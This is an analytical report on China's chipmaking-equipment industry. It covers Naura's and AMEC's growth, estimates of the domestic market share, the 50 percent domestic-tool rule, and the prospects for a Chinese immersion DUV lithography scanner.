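AMEC says two of the harder kinds of etching entered volume production in 2025. One is used in the layers that connect an advanced logic chip's transistors to its wiring, and the other cuts very deep, narrow holes in memory chips. World Journal reports that AMEC's holes in insulating films are 60 to 90 times as deep as they are wide, and flash memory with many layers requires a ratio of roughly 70. In the autumn of 2026, AMEC delivered the first of a new kind of etcher, which removes one material while barely touching adjacent ones, to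 a Chinese customer. The newest transistor designs need such machines, but a first delivery normally begins qualification, so volume production may still be some way off.

Two people told Reuters in December 2025 that SMIC was testing Naura's etchers on a 7-nanometre production line, and that Naura had recently deployed etchers at 14 nanometres (*China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers*). Neither company commented. Naura appears more established at 28 nanometres, where it reportedly supplies 60 percent of SMIC's oxidation and diffusion furnaces, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS.

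Chinese tools may be further along in memory than in logic. Reuters' sources said Naura supplies etchers for flash memory with more than 300 layers, well above the American threshold for advanced flash. Roger Sheng of the research firm Gartner also told ECNS that Naura is a key supplier for one Chinese company's advanced memory chips. Flash makers increase capacity by stacking more layers, which depends less on printing finer patterns than on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest.

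Naura has also developed electrostatic chucks to replace worn ones in Lam Research etchers that Lam could no longer service, according to Reuters' sources. China's ability to make chucks may therefore be greater than Kematek's small deliveries suggest. But Reuters does not give numbers or say whether Naura fires the ceramic itself, and a chuck that keeps an older etcher running does not have to meet the requirements of a new machine for 7-nanometre chips.

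### Growth before and after December 2024

Naura was growing quickly well before the American controls of October 2022. Its revenue rose 40 percent in the first nine months of 2020 and 61 percent in the same months of 2021, according to its third-quarter reports, *2020 年第三季度报告* (2020) and *2021 年第三季度报告* (2021). Revenue for all of 2020 was 6.05 billion yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs import record volumes of US chipmaking equipment*, which drew on an analysis by Nikkei Asia. The table shows more recent results, taken from company reports except for the 2023 growth rate, which comes from a broker's study of Naura, *平台化半导体设备龙头，受益于下游资本开支扩张&国产化率提升*, by 周 and 李 (2026).

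| Period | Naura's revenue (billion yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | Net profit (billion yuan) | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22.1 | 50% | 3.9 | 18% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 35% | 5.6 | 19% |
| 2025 | 39.4 | 31% | 5.5 | 14% |
| First half of 2026 | 20.2 | 25% | 3.4 | 17% |

Naura's revenue growth has slowed every year in percentage terms, but not in yuan. The company added about 7.4 billion yuan of revenue in 2023, 7.8 billion in 2024 and 9.5 billion in 2025, the first full year after BIS put it on the Entity List. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 26 percent higher than a year earlier, according to 吕 and 汤 (2026), analysts at the broker Huatai. The half-year total implies growth of 24 percent in the second quarter. None of these figures shows a sudden break after December 2024.

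AMEC is a useful comparison because BIS left it off the list that December. Its revenue rose 44 percent in the first half of 2025 and 37 percent in the full year, but only 17 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to 3.63 billion yuan, according to finanzen.at's *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment A informierte über die jüngsten Quartalsergebnisse* (2026). AMEC's slowdown suggests that losing American components was not the main reason for Naura's slower growth. Piotech, which BIS did list, grew much faster than either company. Its revenue rose 85 percent in the first nine months of 2025 and 124 percent in the third quarter alone, according to the newspaper 中国证券报.

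Three companies are a small sample, and revenue is a delayed measure of what a toolmaker can build, because it can depend on when a fab accepts a machine, which may be long after delivery. Kaiyuan Securities (2026), another broker, had blamed the timing of acceptances for Naura's revenue in the second quarter of 2025. Some of Naura's 2025 revenue must therefore come from machines it built before BIS listed it, with American parts that it could still buy under licence or already had in stock.

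Profits have not kept up with sales. Naura's net profit fell 2 percent in 2025 and rose only 5 percent in the first half of 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, fell by 1.75 percentage points to 40.1 percent in 2025, and was 37.2 percent in the last quarter. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, said Chinese toolmakers were being squeezed because they undercut one another to win orders that once went to foreign firms. Kaiyuan attributed Naura's lower profit partly to preparations for the advanced tools that will be needed to meet demand for AI chips. Both may be right, but price competition better explains the fall in gross margin, because research costs usually don't affect that measure.

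Naura and AMEC both spend heavily on research. Naura spent 5.37 billion yuan in 2024, or 18 percent of revenue, according to its annual report. AMEC spent 3.74 billion yuan in 2025, or 30 percent of revenue and 53 percent more than the year before. It recorded only 2.47 billion yuan of this as an expense for the year, and presumably treated most of the rest as an investment to write off later. AMEC's reported profit of 2.11 billion yuan is therefore higher than it would have been if the company had expensed all its research spending at once.

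### Why estimates of the domestic share differ

The domestic share is the part of tool purchases in China that goes to Chinese toolmakers. The House Select Committee on the CCP put it at 6 percent in 2020 and 14 percent in 2023. Bernstein's estimates of under a tenth in 2021 and over a quarter in 2026 fit the same trend. CSIS gives much higher figures of 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Its figure for the period before the controls is also higher, at 10 to 15 percent, which suggests that its sources define the market differently, perhaps by leaving out some kinds of tool. The CSIS article does not explain their method.

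Naura and AMEC had a combined revenue of about 39 billion yuan in 2024, or $5.4 billion at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Chinese customers paid the five leading foreign toolmakers $38 billion in their 2024 financial years. To have 25 percent of the Chinese market, Chinese toolmakers would have needed sales of a third of that, or $12.7 billion. That is more than twice the combined revenue of Naura and AMEC, and the other Chinese toolmakers are much smaller. The foreign figure includes services, which makes the Chinese share look too low, but it leaves out smaller foreign toolmakers, which makes the share look too high. Measured in money, a Chinese share in the teens is more plausible for 2024 than 25 percent.

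The committee's numbers are not entirely consistent either. It says Chinese toolmakers had 3.2 percent of the world market and 14 percent of the Chinese market in 2023. Both can be true only if China bought at most 23 percent of the world's tools that year. But the five leading toolmakers got 39 percent of their revenue from China in 2024, so the two shares are probably based on different definitions of the market.

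Measuring the domestic share of equipment by number of machines instead of by value can nearly double it. If a fab buys 50 Chinese machines for $3 million each and 50 foreign ones for $8 million each, the domestic share is 50 percent by number but only 27 percent by value. Counting machines or winning bids will usually give a higher share than measuring value, because Chinese machines tend to be cheaper and the most expensive machines, lithography tools, are nearly all foreign.

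Customs statistics can also understate China's purchases of American tools, because they record where a machine was shipped from rather than where its maker is based. Chinese customs recorded $2 billion of direct shipments from the United States in 2025, a third less than in 2024, according to the Nikkei figures. But Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together reported nearly $19 billion of sales to China in their 2025 financial years. Part of the difference came through Singapore and Malaysia, which shipped $5.7 billion and $3.4 billion of tools to China.

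If the share has risen from 14 percent in 2023 to about 26 percent now, it has gained about four percentage points a year and would reach half in 2032 at that pace. Growth might speed up if fabs also replace foreign tools at advanced nodes, or slow down once Chinese firms have won most of the easier orders and much of what remains is lithography.

### From cleaning to lithography

CSET calculated Chinese firms' share of world sales of each type of tool, which was 11 percent for etchers. Its data do not record where each sale took place, but they allow a rough estimate of those firms' share of the Chinese market. If China bought 39 percent of the world's etchers in 2024, in line with the share of the five leading toolmakers' revenue that came from China, and Chinese firms sold nearly all their etchers at home, they would have had about 28 percent of the Chinese market. The same calculation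 gives 18 percent for deposition tools. The table compares these figures with other estimates.

| Type of tool | Chinese share of world sales, 2024 | Chinese share of sales in China | Main Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist stripping | 35% | About 50% in 2025, together with cleaning | Mattson, Naura |
| Dry etching | 11% | Roughly 28% in 2024 and 31% in 2026 | Naura, AMEC |
| Deposition | 7% | Roughly 18% in 2024 | Naura, Piotech |
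| Polishing | Almost 11% in 2023 | No reliable estimate | Hwatsing |
| Lithography | At most 4% | Very low | SMEE |

The 31 percent figure for etching comes from World Journal, which does not say how it was calculated. The same article says AMEC has more than 60 percent of the Chinese market for capacitively coupled etchers, which mainly cut insulating films. If these made up half of the etching market by value, AMEC's sales of them would account for at least 30 percent of that market. That would leave almost nothing of the 31 percent for Naura, which sells about as many etchers as AMEC. One of the two figures probably counts something narrower, such as machines on certain production lines. CSIS puts the domestic share of etching and deposition at 40 percent, which also looks high compared with the sales figures.

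The 35 percent Chinese share in stripping is impressive, but world sales of dry stripping tools were only about $300 million in 2024, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etchers. Most of the Chinese share also belongs to Mattson, an American-based company that counts as Chinese because Beijing E-Town, a Chinese investor, bought it in 2016. Naura entered this market in 2024 and took 7 percent of it in its first year.

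Analysts cited by Reuters estimate that China now meets roughly half of its own needs for stripping and cleaning tools combined, with Naura as the local leader. In wet cleaning, however, Naura is smaller than ACM Research, which is listed in New York but operates mainly through a Shanghai subsidiary. Naura's wet tools brought in somewhat more than 500 million yuan in the first half of 2025, while ACM sold about $181 million (1.3 billion yuan) of cleaning machines in the third quarter alone. The ACM figure is calculated from MarketBeat's *ACM Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, which reported that ACM's cleaning sales grew 16 percent to $211 million a year later.

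ACM aims to win 60 percent of China's market for cleaning tools in the long term. Machines that use hot sulphuric acid and hydrogen peroxide make up about a third of that market, and ACM expects to deliver more than 20 of them in 2026. Its orders in the first nine months of 2026 were almost two and a half times those of a year earlier, and most were for newer products. Growth is shifting from cleaning to other steps, with sales of plating machines, furnaces and related tools up 83 percent in the third quarter.

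Naura's share of the world market for physical vapour deposition tools, which coat wafers with atoms knocked or evaporated from a solid source, rose from 1 percent in 2019 to 10 percent in 2024. Piotech won nearly all of its 4 percent share of the chemical vapour deposition market in two years. But Chinese firms gained no share in atomic layer deposition, which matters most at advanced nodes. Their share of the world market for polishing tools rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, nearly all of it thanks to Hwatsing, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University.

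CSET found that Chinese firms had gained ground in six segments, which do not include measurement and inspection tools. These tools are hard to make because they must find defects much smaller than a dust particle across a whole wafer without delaying production. They also depend on precise optics and fast detectors, which a Chinese firm would find harder to buy than pumps and valves.

### The 50 percent requirement

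China now requires chipmakers to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment when they add capacity, Reuters reported in December 2025. The rule is not public, but three people familiar with it said authorities had told chipmakers in recent months to prove through their tenders that at least half their equipment would be Chinese. The authorities typically reject applications that fall short, though they allow some flexibility when supply is limited. They also relax the rule for advanced lines, where some tools have no Chinese version. One source said the authorities eventually want fabs to use only domestic tools. China's industry ministry did not respond to Reuters.

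It is unclear whether the 50 percent refers to the number of machines or the money spent on them, and the difference could be large, as in the example of the fab with 100 machines. Either way, the requirement is not an estimate of the current domestic share, because it applies only to new capacity that needs state approval. The share also includes machines that existing fabs buy as replacements or upgrades, and foreign machines ordered before the rule took effect.

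One of Reuters' sources said that the rule had sped up Naura's progress in etching. This may well be true of the tests at SMIC, but the rule can explain little of Naura's growth up to 2025, because officials had introduced it only months before and fabs usually take longer than that to qualify a tool. The earlier American controls probably had more influence. A former Naura employee said that SMIC had preferred American equipment and rarely gave Chinese firms a chance until the restrictions of 2023 left it no choice.

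Testing in a working fab shows a toolmaker which faults appear only after thousands of wafers and lets it try out fixes on the same line. The fab takes a risk, since a bad machine can ruin wafers that other machines have already processed for weeks. But under the 50 percent rule, a fab that needs approval for an expansion must buy Chinese tools anyway, which gives it a strong reason to accept that risk and help improve them. CSET cites Hwatsing, which says that SMIC, Hua Hong and China's two leading memory makers help its research by using its polishing machines.

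The government can also influence the fabs it owns. The House Select Committee found that 69 percent of the five foreign toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024 came from state-owned companies. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China were still growing, but much more slowly than if Chinese chipmakers were not replacing American equipment. The requirement could hurt their sales further, even in chipmaking steps where Washington allows them to sell.

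### State money and SiCarrier

The third phase of the Big Fund began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $49 billion), 64 times what Naura spent on research that year. The House Select Committee puts the first two phases at $52 billion, for a total of roughly $100 billion across all three, and estimates direct state funding between 2014 and 2021 at another $73 billion. CSIS puts all public funding so far at $150 billion. These figures cover the whole chip industry, including fabs and chip designers, and announced capital is not the same as money spent.

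The Big Fund's investments in toolmakers came mainly from its second phase, according to CSET, and Chinese analysts expect equipment, especially lithography, to remain a priority in the third. Money for fabs also helps toolmakers, because fabs spend most of their budgets on equipment. But the House Select Committee suggests that Chinese toolmakers may already have about as much capital as they can use. They also need experienced engineers and time on working production lines, which money cannot provide quickly.

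SiCarrier, a state-owned toolmaker in Shenzhen, has the backing of the city and Huawei. Huawei designs AI chips and has Chinese fabs make them. It can therefore tell SiCarrier what its future chips will require and, as an important customer of those fabs, encourage them to test SiCarrier's tools. Naura and AMEC have to win such opportunities without a chip designer's backing.

SiCarrier's progress is much harder to judge than its rivals' because there are no comparable figures for its sales, research or margins. Its role in the 7-nanometre work at Huali, the Hua Hong subsidiary that BIS targeted in April 2026, is also unclear. If Huali is using SiCarrier's machines, their use could range from early trials to several steps in production, which would show much more progress by China than trials would. As a new competitor with state money, SiCarrier may also add to the price pressure that is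 already reducing Naura's margins. CSET expects mergers to leave China with a few strong toolmakers, and one of Reuters' sources predicted that two or three would dominate.

### Foreign parts in Chinese machines

A machine counts as domestic if a Chinese company sells it, even if most of its components are foreign. Few public figures exist on the foreign content of particular machines. The best general estimate is still Yole Group's forecast of a 13.5 percent Chinese share of subsystems in 2024, though the share can be much higher for some parts at individual toolmakers, as it is for Piotech's power supplies.

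The domestic share counts the full price of a Chinese machine, including its foreign parts. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese toolmaker with Naura's gross margin sells a machine for 10 million yuan and spends about 6 million making it. If it spends 5 million of this on components and half of that goes to foreign suppliers, 25 percent of the price goes abroad. If all Chinese machines were like this one, a domestic share of 26 percent would mean that less than 20 percent of the value was made in China. Foreign machines also contain some Chinese parts, such as the gas lines that Fortune Precision sells to Tokyo Electron, but these probably account for a much smaller part of their value.

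Even this adjusted figure overstates China's independence, because a toolmaker needs every part. If an etcher has 29 Chinese components and a Japanese chuck, the chuck may account for only a few percent of the etcher's value, but the toolmaker cannot deliver the etcher without it. The Chinese components may also contain foreign chips, as Hengyunchang's generators do. So a fab that meets the 50 percent requirement might not be able to get half of its tools if foreign suppliers stopped selling components to China.

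Stockpiles can hide this dependence for a while. Naura held about 30 billion yuan of inventory at the end of September 2025, more than 15 months of its direct production costs. Some of this is probably machines that fabs have not yet accepted, and some is probably components that Naura bought in case supplies stopped. Its latest results run to June 2026, only 19 months after BIS listed it, so its sales in late 2026 and 2027 will be a better test of how well it can do without American parts.

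## The Chinese DUV lithography machine

Chinese companies have built immersion DUV scanners, the type of lithography machine that SMIC uses to make AI chips, and several chipmakers were testing them in the autumn of 2026. Reported plans for this year range from five machines to twelve, while China imported about 90 a year from ASML in 2024 and 2025. Nobody has published the Chinese machines' speed or accuracy, and the best-known one reportedly has a German lens. A Chinese scanner could plausibly be mass-producing older chips around 2030, but according to most detailed forecasts, one that can mass-produce AI chips will come several years later.

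### How an immersion scanner prints a pattern

A scanner works like a slide projector that shrinks the picture. Laser light shines through a mask, and a lens projects the mask's pattern onto the photoresist. The mask is a glass plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip at four times its final size. The scanner exposes one field of the wafer at a time, at most 26 by 33 millimetres. The mask and wafer slide in opposite directions while a narrow strip of light sweeps across the field, and then the wafer moves to bring the next field into position.

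A short formula gives the finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure:

R = k1 · λ / NA

R is half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus onto the wafer, and a wider cone allows finer detail. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the mask, the photoresist and the angle of the light, and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

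In air, NA cannot exceed 1, and the best dry lenses reach about 0.93. An immersion scanner keeps a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. For λ = 193 nanometres, the theoretical limit for R is then a quarter of λ/NA, or 36 nanometres. With a more practical k1 of 0.27, R is 39 nanometres, so the lines are 77 nanometres apart. A dry scanner with the same k1 can print lines no closer than 112 nanometres apart. The finest wiring in a 28-nanometre chip has a spacing of about 90 nanometres, so an immersion scanner can print it in one exposure but a dry scanner cannot.

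Because the cone of light is wide, the image is sharp only within a very thin layer. At an NA of 1.35, the surface of the wafer has to stay within roughly 100 nanometres of the right height, about a thousandth of the thickness of a sheet of paper.

### What the hard parts must achieve

The laser sends an electric discharge through a gas that contains argon and fluorine. The two form short-lived molecules, which give off 193-nanometre light as they break apart. The laser fires thousands of pulses a second, and their energy has to stay steady because it determines how wide the printed lines are. The light must also have a very narrow range of wavelengths. Very few lens materials let 193-nanometre light through, so lens makers can't correct for colour as camera makers do, and a spread of even a thousandth of a nanometre would blur the image. The laser has to run day and night, even though fluorine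 corrodes the inside of it.

The projection lens is a column of large glass elements weighing about a tonne. Their combined errors must stay around a nanometre or less across the whole field. The glass absorbs a little of the light and warms up, so the machine constantly adjusts some of the elements to keep the image accurate. The water between the lens and the wafer must stay free of bubbles and remain under the lens as the wafer moves quickly, without leaving droplets on it.

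A scanner that processes 275 wafers an hour spends 13 seconds on each. With about 100 fields on a wafer, the wafer stage has an eighth of a second to accelerate, scan a field at constant speed and brake. At 0.8 metres a second, the stage travels 800 nanometres in a millionth of a second, ten times the spacing of the finest lines. The mask has to move exactly four times as fast, and the two must stay synchronised to within a few nanometres.

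Position sensors make this possible. Some track the stages continuously, others detect alignment marks from earlier layers, and others map the height of the wafer. Modern scanners have two wafer stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another.

### Repeated patterning and overlay

In a 7-nanometre-class chip, the wires are about 40 nanometres apart and parts of the transistors about 30. Chipmakers reach these spacings with an immersion scanner by building up one layer from several simpler patterns. They can print every second line, etch it, and then print and etch the lines in between. Or they can print a set of lines, coat the sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, which leaves two lines of film for each printed one. The film method halves the spacing from 77 to 39 nanometres, enough for the wiring. Repeating it brings the spacing down to 19 nanometres, more than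 enough for the transistors. It needs only one fine exposure but many deposition and etching steps, in which Chinese toolmakers are stronger than in lithography. SiCarrier has patented a version intended for 5-nanometre-class chips.

SMIC has sold 7-nanometre chips since 2022 without an EUV machine, but it made them on ASML scanners. According to Ball's testimony for the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), all of China's advanced AI chips, and the fast memory they need, depend on ASML's immersion machines. The process is expensive. According to an April 2026 report by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of the most critical layers need two to four exposures each. The institute also cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that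 as few as 20 percent of the chips work.

One reason for the low yield is overlay error, the distance by which a pattern misses its intended position over earlier ones. If lines and gaps are each 20 nanometres wide and every second line shifts by 5 nanometres, one gap narrows to 15 nanometres and the next widens to 25. Larger shifts cause short circuits or broken connections. Chris Mack, a lithography expert interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, explained that these errors accumulate with each additional exposure. Designers can leave more room around each feature, but this makes the chips larger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

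A small improvement in overlay can make a large difference to yield. Suppose a chip has ten critical alignments and fails if any of them is off by more than 5 nanometres. Engineers usually quote overlay as the distance that 99.7 percent of errors stay within. If the errors follow a bell curve, practically all the chips would survive with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres, 97 percent with 5 nanometres, and 53 percent with 8 nanometres. The tolerance is invented, and real errors tend to affect neighbouring chips together. Still, a scanner with three times the overlay error of its rival could clearly be useless for the same layer.

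### SMEE's long struggle

SMEE began in 2002 as the lead company in a state programme to build a dry 193-nanometre scanner. The programme fell well short, and the government started a new one in 2008. According to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American research group, SMEE has steadily sold only its simplest type of machine, called i-line, which uses 365-nanometre light. Its KrF machine, which used 248-nanometre light, brought in about $50 million in the early 2010s before SMEE discontinued it for lack of interest.

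SMEE built a prototype of its dry 193-nanometre machine, the SSA600, in 2011. The company said in May 2025 that the SSA600 was in mass production for 90-nanometre chips, but the AI Futures Project calls its sales negligible. China missed its official targets. Under the 2015 roadmap, Chinese companies were to supply half of the country's 90-nanometre lithography machines before 2020 and produce immersion machines before 2025, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

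SMEE's immersion scanner, the SSA800, is harder to assess. A shareholder announced in December 2023 that SMEE had developed a 28-nanometre machine, then withdrew the statement. Two years later, SMEE won a government contract for the SSC800/10, a KrF machine whose model number led to speculation that it was the 28-nanometre scanner. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, the contract was worth about 110 million yuan and specified an overlay of 15 nanometres, six times the 2.5 nanometres of ASML's best immersion scanners. In March 2026, SMEE reportedly said that its 28-nanometre immersion scanner was in the last stage of customer testing, but the source is a post on a Chinese finance site.

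There is better evidence of progress with simpler machines. In November 2026, SMEE exhibited a model of its new dry platform, which comes in i-line and KrF versions. The company told the state newspaper Global Times (*China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*) that leading Chinese logic and memory makers were using several of the machines in production, and that the machines had processed more than 10 million wafers and were in working order over 92 percent of the time.

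Ten scanners could reach SMEE's total of ten million wafers in ten months, if the company counts each pass of a wafer through a machine. A scanner that exposes 150 wafers an hour for 8,000 hours a year handles 1.2 million. Even that much use would be a real change for SMEE, whose machines fabs used to avoid. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its fab.

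### Yuliangsheng and Aishengna

Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company apparently founded in 2022, has moved faster. It grew out of SiCarrier, which is widely reported to have ties to Huawei. Huawei denies that SiCarrier is an affiliate, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner designed for 28-nanometre chips and hoped to use it for 7-nanometre chips through multiple patterning. The newspaper compared the scanner to the NXT:1950i, which ASML introduced in 2008 for 32-nanometre-class chips. TrendForce's *Decoding China's Lithography Push to Challenge ASML* (2025) repeated a YouTube channel's claim that three fabs had each received one of the machines.

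Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group became known only in July 2026, when The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* led Reuters to identify it as the manufacturer. The state-owned company was founded in August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital. It has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE and shares a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. None of the three companies answered requests for comment. The merger is consistent with a March 2026 call for consolidation by senior Chinese chip executives, who described the country's toolmaking industry as "small, fragmented, and weak".

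Aishengna reportedly plans to build about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five, though other reports that week expected deliveries later in the year. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), the *Financial Times* gave a higher number in September, twelve machines by the end of 2026, and attributed them to Yuliangsheng. The two programmes overlap so much that adding five and twelve would probably count some machines twice. The higher number might also include prototypes.

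According to the September report, which has the most recent details of the tests, engineers at SMIC and on Huawei's own production lines were trying out the scanner on relatively simple chips while they refined it. 聯合新聞網's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, a Taiwanese account of the same report, says SMIC has also used the scanner with repeated patterning to make 7-nanometre chips. It adds that matching the productivity of ASML's machines could take years of further testing and adjustment. ASML's best immersion scanners process 330 wafers an hour. A few chips can work even when yield is very low, and neither SMIC nor the toolmakers have released figures for throughput, overlay or the share of working chips.

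"Mass production" therefore overstates the machines' progress. They have moved from the laboratory to qualification, and SMIC still relies on ASML's scanners for its commercial output.

### Who makes the parts

Most parts in the new scanners are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). It is unclear which ones. The laser is an obvious candidate because Japan's Gigaphoton is one of the two dominant suppliers of these lasers, but this is a guess. The table shows what is known about the hardest parts.

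| Part | Leading foreign makers | Chinese developer | Reported progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon fluoride laser | Cymer (owned by ASML) and Gigaphoton | RSLaser | In SMEE's older machines, and reportedly in its 28-nanometre scanner under test |
| Projection lens | Zeiss, for ASML | Fujian Zhiqi Photonics | In development, with Zeiss lenses reported in Yuliangsheng's scanner |
| Wafer stages | ASML and Nikon, for their own scanners | U-Precision and SMEE | Working in SMEE's dry machines, but no published results for immersion |
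| Position sensors | ASML and Nikon, for their own scanners | SMEE | Working in SMEE's dry machines, but supplier for Yuliangsheng unclear |

The lens is probably the worst bottleneck. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses Zeiss lenses, though Zeiss told the *Financial Times* that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. People in the industry suggested that the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. If so, they came from ASML scanners, and putting one in a Chinese machine would add no capacity unless the original scanner was broken or too old to be useful. Salvaged lenses can help engineers develop the rest of the machine, but they are a poor basis for building 20 scanners a year.

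Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, the company that might replace Zeiss, was founded only in 2022. Its parent, Castech, is a leading maker of optical crystals for lasers and has named ASML and Huawei as customers. Two funds linked to Huawei have invested in Zhiqi. Castech's experience with crystals should help with materials and polishing, but Zhiqi still has to show that it can make a complete immersion lens, and then many that perform alike.

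RSLaser, a Beijing company that Huawei also backs, is further along; its lasers already run in SMEE machines. According to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei sfida ASML*, its remaining difficulty is keeping the laser stable and free of temperature problems in continuous operation. The current fab trials should help RSLaser find such faults.

SMEE says it has full domestic control of the lenses, stages and sensors in its new dry platform. But HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主*, a Hong Kong news report on the same machines, puts the Chinese share of key parts at just over 90 percent, so a few important parts may still be foreign. A dry KrF scanner also tolerates larger errors than an immersion scanner, and its lens does not have to work through water. SMEE's success with these parts shows that Chinese firms can build a complete production scanner, but it does not show that they can already meet the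 requirements of an immersion scanner working at 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35.

Export controls could still delay the immersion scanner because it uses Japanese parts. But suppliers in China caused the delays reported in 2026, so the programme might fall behind schedule even with unrestricted access to foreign components.

### The imported machines

China needs its own DUV machine less urgently because it already has many imported scanners. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese customers bought close to 90 of the 129 argon fluoride immersion scanners that ASML shipped in 2024, and that China has several hundred DUV machines in total. The AI Futures Project counts about 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024. That count probably includes only immersion machines, because ASML shipped 374 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024 alone.

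Nick Brown, a co-founder of the new American think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, made a more recent count in his paper *DUV Immersion Lithography: The Foundation of US AI Compute Advantage*. In an October 2026 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, he put China's imports at about 90 immersion systems a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two thirds of ASML's immersion exports. Adding his 2025 figure to the AI Futures count gives roughly 270 machines since 2021, though the two counts may use different methods.

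If each were as productive as an ASML machine, five Chinese scanners would add less than 6 percent of the capacity China imported in a typical recent year, and 20 would add 22 percent. At half the speed, 20 would add 11 percent. Replacing all 270 imported machines at 20 a year would take more than 13 years.

Many of the imports are legal. The Dutch government still allows sales of one model, the NXT:1980i, to certain Chinese firms for making older chips, although the machine can also make 7-nanometre chips. Brown calls this a "cannonball-sized hole" in the controls. He calculated that China's present stock of scanners could produce about a tenth as many AI chips as America does, if China had all the other tools it needed and used every scanner for AI chips. With that stock, China could not catch up through 2035. If imports continued at the 2024–25 rate, China might come close to parity within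 ten years, but only if it gave AI chips priority and American growth slowed.

Imports may already be falling. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 33 percent in 2025. The drop may not hurt Chinese chipmakers soon, because CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. These stockpiles also give the two companies less reason to try a domestic scanner.

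### When a Chinese scanner could be in volume production

Forecasts differ partly because they refer to different achievements. The table draws on the AI Futures Project, Brown's interview, TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*.

| Forecaster | Achievement | Date | Grounds |
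|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, September 2026 | China has its own advanced lithography machines | By 2030 | China's strength in high-volume manufacturing |
| UBS, a Swiss bank, September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion scanners | 2028 to 2031 | Growth in Chinese patents, especially for lasers and light sources |
| Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Widespread use of Chinese immersion scanners in production | Unlikely before 2028–2029 | Usual time for qualification |
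| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use of scanners capable of 7 nanometres | 2032 to 2038 | ASML's own pace of development |
| Nick Brown, October 2026 | Scanners good enough for AI chips, in numbers that greatly expand output | Not until into the 2030s | Lithography's difficulty, reflected in tool prices and ASML's research spending |

The programme's own schedule is more ambitious, and SMIC reportedly aims to use the Yuliangsheng scanner in production from 2027. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have DUV machines made entirely of domestic parts by 2030. ASML's chief executive, whose company would lose most from a Chinese rival, said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind.

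The AI Futures Project shows its reasoning in the most detail. It treats the Yuliangsheng prototype of 2025 as roughly equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML introduced a scanner capable of 7-nanometre production eight years after 2007, and TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips commercially eleven years after. Adding these intervals to 2025 gives 2033 for a comparable Chinese scanner and 2036 for commercial production. The project also makes a second calculation from the whole industry's progress. Commercial 7-nanometre production began 30 years after the first DUV research machine and 27 years after ASML's first KrF scanner. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032, and adding 27 to its first KrF machine in 2011 gives 2038.

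These dates are based on the history of one company, and the actual dates may be earlier. ASML and its customers had to work out how to make 7-nanometre chips with immersion scanners, while SMIC already makes them this way. Chinese engineers can take apart ASML machines, hire people who worked on them and skip approaches that failed. TSMC also had no use for 7-nanometre scanners until the rest of its process was ready, so part of the eleven years had little to do with lithography. On the other hand, ASML could rely on Zeiss and other suppliers with decades of experience, while the Chinese scanner depends on much younger firms. A delay at any one of them could hold up the whole machine.

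UBS's earlier date is compatible with the AI Futures forecast. UBS compares China's current ability to ASML's around 2004, when ASML shipped its first immersion scanner. ASML introduced the NXT:1950i four years later, so high-volume production of a 28-nanometre scanner within two to five years would match ASML's pace. Making 7-nanometre chips at a profit took ASML's customers another decade. Patents are weak evidence for either date because they show what companies are working on, not how reliably the equipment runs. Huang's forecast is too vague to test because "advanced" could mean either kind of machine.

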